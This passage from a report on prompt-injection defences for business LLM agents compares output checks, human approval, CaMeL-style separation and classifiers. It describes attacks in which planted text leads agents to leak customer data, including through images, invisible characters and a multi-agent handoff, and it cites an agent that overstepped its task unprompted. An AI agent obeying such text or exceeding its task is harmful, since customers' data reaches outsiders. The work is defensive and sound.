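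Ordinary code can also inspect each reply before it is sent. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) compared nine set-ups, and only this kind of check prevented every leak, across 15,000 attacks. The attackers in that test wanted particular secrets, which a program can recognise more easily than customer data in general. The pump company could reject any draft that contains another lead's email address or telephone number, but an attacker might tell the agent to disguise these details. The check should also strip invisible characters, which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn an agent could use to hide data in a reply that looks harmless.

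Having a person confirm a message before the agent sends it is the most flexible control on outgoing data, and Salesforce chose it in response to PipeLeak. But OpenAI points out that approving the final message doesn't change the fact that the agent has already read sensitive records, or block other ways for data to leave. ForcedLeak, for example, used an image to send data out.

### Designs that separate instructions from data

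Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that any general-purpose agent built on current models can reliably resist planted instructions. They propose six patterns for designing agents with narrower jobs, so that untrusted text an agent has read cannot trigger a consequential action.

| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Influence the choice, if the model reads it as the request | Handles only requests that developers foresaw |
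| Plan then execute | The agent fixes its tool calls before reading outside text | Change the contents of a planned email | The agent cannot change course after reading |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about its own document | The task must split into simple questions |
| Dual LLM | A model with tools plans the work, and a model without tools reads outside text | Falsify the results, which the planner handles without seeing them | The planner cannot react to what the text contains |
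| Code then execute | The planner writes a complete program, which software then runs | Falsify the data that the program handles | The planner must foresee every step |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the request before the model writes its answer | Influence the initial search | The answer may ignore details of the request |

"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" applies its patterns to ten imagined products, including a customer-service chatbot and a tool for screening CVs, but doesn't measure how well the patterns work.

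Researchers have tested CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system that combines the dual-LLM and code-then-execute patterns. Willison called it a promising new direction after two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress". Suppose the saleswoman asks the agent to email each new lead the delivery time for the pump named in their enquiry. A planning model receives her request and descriptions of the tools, but none of the enquiries. It writes a program that fetches the leads, gets the product name from each enquiry, looks up the delivery time and sends the email. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads each enquiry and returns the product name. Other software runs the program and records where each piece of data came from. Before every tool call, it can check a policy, such as a ban on sending one customer's data to another.

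An instruction to look up the other leads has no effect here, because the program contains no such step and the model that reads the instruction cannot add one. The planning model needs the format of each tool's output in advance, so the company must document its tools more thoroughly than usual.

According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's developers reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. None of the attacks it was designed to stop succeeded. It used about 2.8 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, which raises the cost of each task.

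*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) later tested CaMeL with five models in multi-agent systems. Average attack success fell from 12.9% to 0.2%. Completion of a separate set of ordinary work tasks also fell, by an average of 21.6 percentage points across all five models and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Better models seem to plan better programs, so this loss may continue to shrink.

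The security gain depended on the model. GPT-4.1 obeyed 36.1% of the attacks without CaMeL and 0.5% with it, whereas GPT-5.5 resisted them all even without CaMeL. For a company using GPT-5.5, CaMeL had a drawback but no security benefit in this test. It could still be worthwhile as protection against attacks outside the fixed set tested, because it doesn't rely on the model recognising them.

All the attacks that still succeeded exploited the point where one agent passed work to another. In a separate demonstration, Peters-Gill and colleagues planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. The agent that read the database and the agent in charge both handled it safely as data. But the agent in charge then included a summary containing the instruction in its request to a third agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.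 The same thing could happen if a company's helpdesk agent passed its note about a ticket to a developer's agent. Sending instructions and data through separate channels reduced attack success to zero, but lowered scores on ordinary work tasks by another 3.2 points on average.

CaMeL is also less suited to requests like "answer the simple submissions", because the agent's actions depend on what strangers have written and a program fixed in advance can't fully specify them. Narisetty and colleagues consider such tasks the deepest unsolved problem for these designs. The usual response is to ask the user for approval.

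### An enquiry reduced to three fields

The pump company can apply the same idea without installing CaMeL. A model with no tools reads each enquiry and fills in the company's name, its country and the product it wants. The country must come from a list of 200 and the product from a list of 60, and ordinary code rejects any other value. A second agent, which can query the CRM, receives only these fields and drafts a quotation, which code sends to the email address on the form.

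A stranger can still take complete control of the model that reads the enquiry, but the two lists limit its output to 12,000 combinations of country and product, none of which is an instruction. The agent that could fetch other leads' addresses therefore never receives a request for them, or an image URL like the one in ForcedLeak.

The company name is the weak point because the form cannot limit it to a short list of options. Web-to-Lead allows 40 characters for it, which is enough for a brief command. Code can search the CRM for the name and give the agent only a record number or the words "no match", so the agent never reads anything the submitter wrote.

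False data still gets through. If a stranger gives the name of an existing customer, the agent may look up that customer's discount and send it to the stranger. The company could require the sender's email domain to match one on the customer's record and otherwise quote list prices. This would sometimes inconvenience a real customer who wrote from a new address, but it is an ordinary fraud check that doesn't depend on how a model reads the message.

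The three fields also leave out much of what salespeople need. An enquirer might explain that his pump fails at high temperatures and that he needs a replacement before a factory shutdown. The model without tools could summarise this for staff, provided the summary appears as plain text and no other agent reads it. Planted text could still make the summary misleading, for example by adding a false claim that a manager has approved a discount. Staff would have to check such claims against the company's own records.

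The hardest problem comes later, when the saleswoman asks her usual CRM assistant what the enquirer wanted. If the assistant opens the original record, it reads the full message with all her permissions, so the separation achieves nothing. Salesforce's Einstein had a similar weakness with follow-up questions. Her company could store original messages in a field that staff can read but agents can't. It would have to restrict every copy in the same way, including any in the developers' tracker.

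*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) tests a more general solution. The system stores outside text with a label recording how far to trust it, and shows later planning models only a description of what is stored. In tests where planted text could take effect during a later question, attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time. But turning on the trust checks reduced the share of tasks completed from 62.5% to 35.3%, mainly because the system blocked untrusted data from influencing important actions. Much of a sales department's work depends on using untrusted data in this way. Keeping original messages in a separate field is less thorough but would probably interfere less with that work.

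Nobody appears to have tested this three-field arrangement on a real enquiry form. The case for it rests on what the second agent receives, which anyone can inspect, rather than on an attack success rate. The arrangement is unnecessary where the form can offer a menu of products. It is most useful for support mailboxes, where customers write in their own words instead of filling in fields.

### Whether filters are worth having

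Vendors argue that several imperfect layers together reduce the risk. Critics such as Willison reply that a filter that catches 99% of attacks still fails against someone who keeps trying. Both claims can be true. If 1% of attacks pass the filter and the agent follows all of those, an attacker who makes 200 attempts has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. If the agent follows only 2% of those that pass, the chance falls to about 4%.

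That second figure assumes that text that gets past the filter is no more likely than other text to work on the agent. But an attacker who studies both will look for text that works on both. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that, in tests where attackers could adapt, they defeated most defences that rely on a model to recognise attacks, including some that had stopped about 99% of fixed attacks.

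The best recent evidence for the vendors concerns filters that check an agent's actions as well as the text it reads. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a classifier that checks whether each action matches what the user wanted, which a filter on a public form cannot do. Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to run a comparison across 72 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of attacks succeeded when the model had full access and 5.83% when OpenAI's automatic reviewer checked its actions, a reduction of about two thirds. No attack succeeded against three Claude models with Anthropic's classifier, but only 0.09% had succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it, so the test is weak evidence of how much the classifier helped.

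Anthropic also had Apollo Research attack the classifier and used the results to improve it. The share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%, though this was measured partly on examples Anthropic had already seen. The tests involved coding agents, not sales agents. Anthropic was promoting the product, but it acknowledges that the classifier doesn't eliminate risk. OpenAI says that advisory checks should never be the only protection against an action that must not happen automatically.

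The vendors therefore concede much of Willison's argument in their own advice. A filter is useful where an occasional failure is tolerable, such as a misleading summary that an employee will check. It is not enough to protect a customer list, because a single successful attack may expose the list and the company cannot get the data back.

### When staff approve hundreds of replies

Human confirmation has a similar weakness, since people stop reading what they approve. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so it also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, including one clearly dangerous command among the requests in each session. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

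If support staff performed like this, they would miss about 19 of every 20 attacks by the end of a busy morning. Real staff may be more careful, since the testers were not working on their own projects. Anthropic was also making the case for its automatic alternative. But staff might also do worse, because a reply with a few extra customer details is harder to spot than a clearly dangerous command.

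People approve fewer unsafe requests when the approval prompt gives them more relevant information. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 80 volunteers approved or rejected an agent's requests. In one scenario, the agent asked to send an auditor a file containing the full invoice data, although the user had allowed the auditor to receive only summary totals. Participants approved 55.0% of unsafe requests with an ordinary prompt, and 24.2% when the prompt also showed the user's original restriction, where the file came from and what sending it would do. Half of the requests were unsafe, so participants had more reason to be suspicious than staff who might see one attack in a year.

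The fuller prompt took about twice as long, with a median of 33.2 seconds per decision instead of 16.3. For an employee who approves 300 replies a day, that is nearly three hours instead of about an hour and 20 minutes. Staff may therefore try to avoid the prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports about agents that work with files, and in 80 of them automatic approval had contributed to the problem.

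Standing rules can reduce the number of approval requests, but they help only if they allow or block an action without asking the employee. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, let some participants choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as sending information. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and approved most of the unwanted actions when asked. They blocked fewer of these actions than participants who were asked about every action. The agent in this study exceeded its task without any planted text, but an employee would face much the same decision after an injection.

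A company should ask staff to confirm an agent's actions only in the few cases that need judgement. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that Claude Code needed 84% fewer permission prompts when it could act freely inside a restricted environment. A helpdesk could similarly let its agent send fixed replies that contain only public information, but require staff approval for refunds and changes of address. The software should block any reply to a new enquirer that contains other customers' details, without asking staff.
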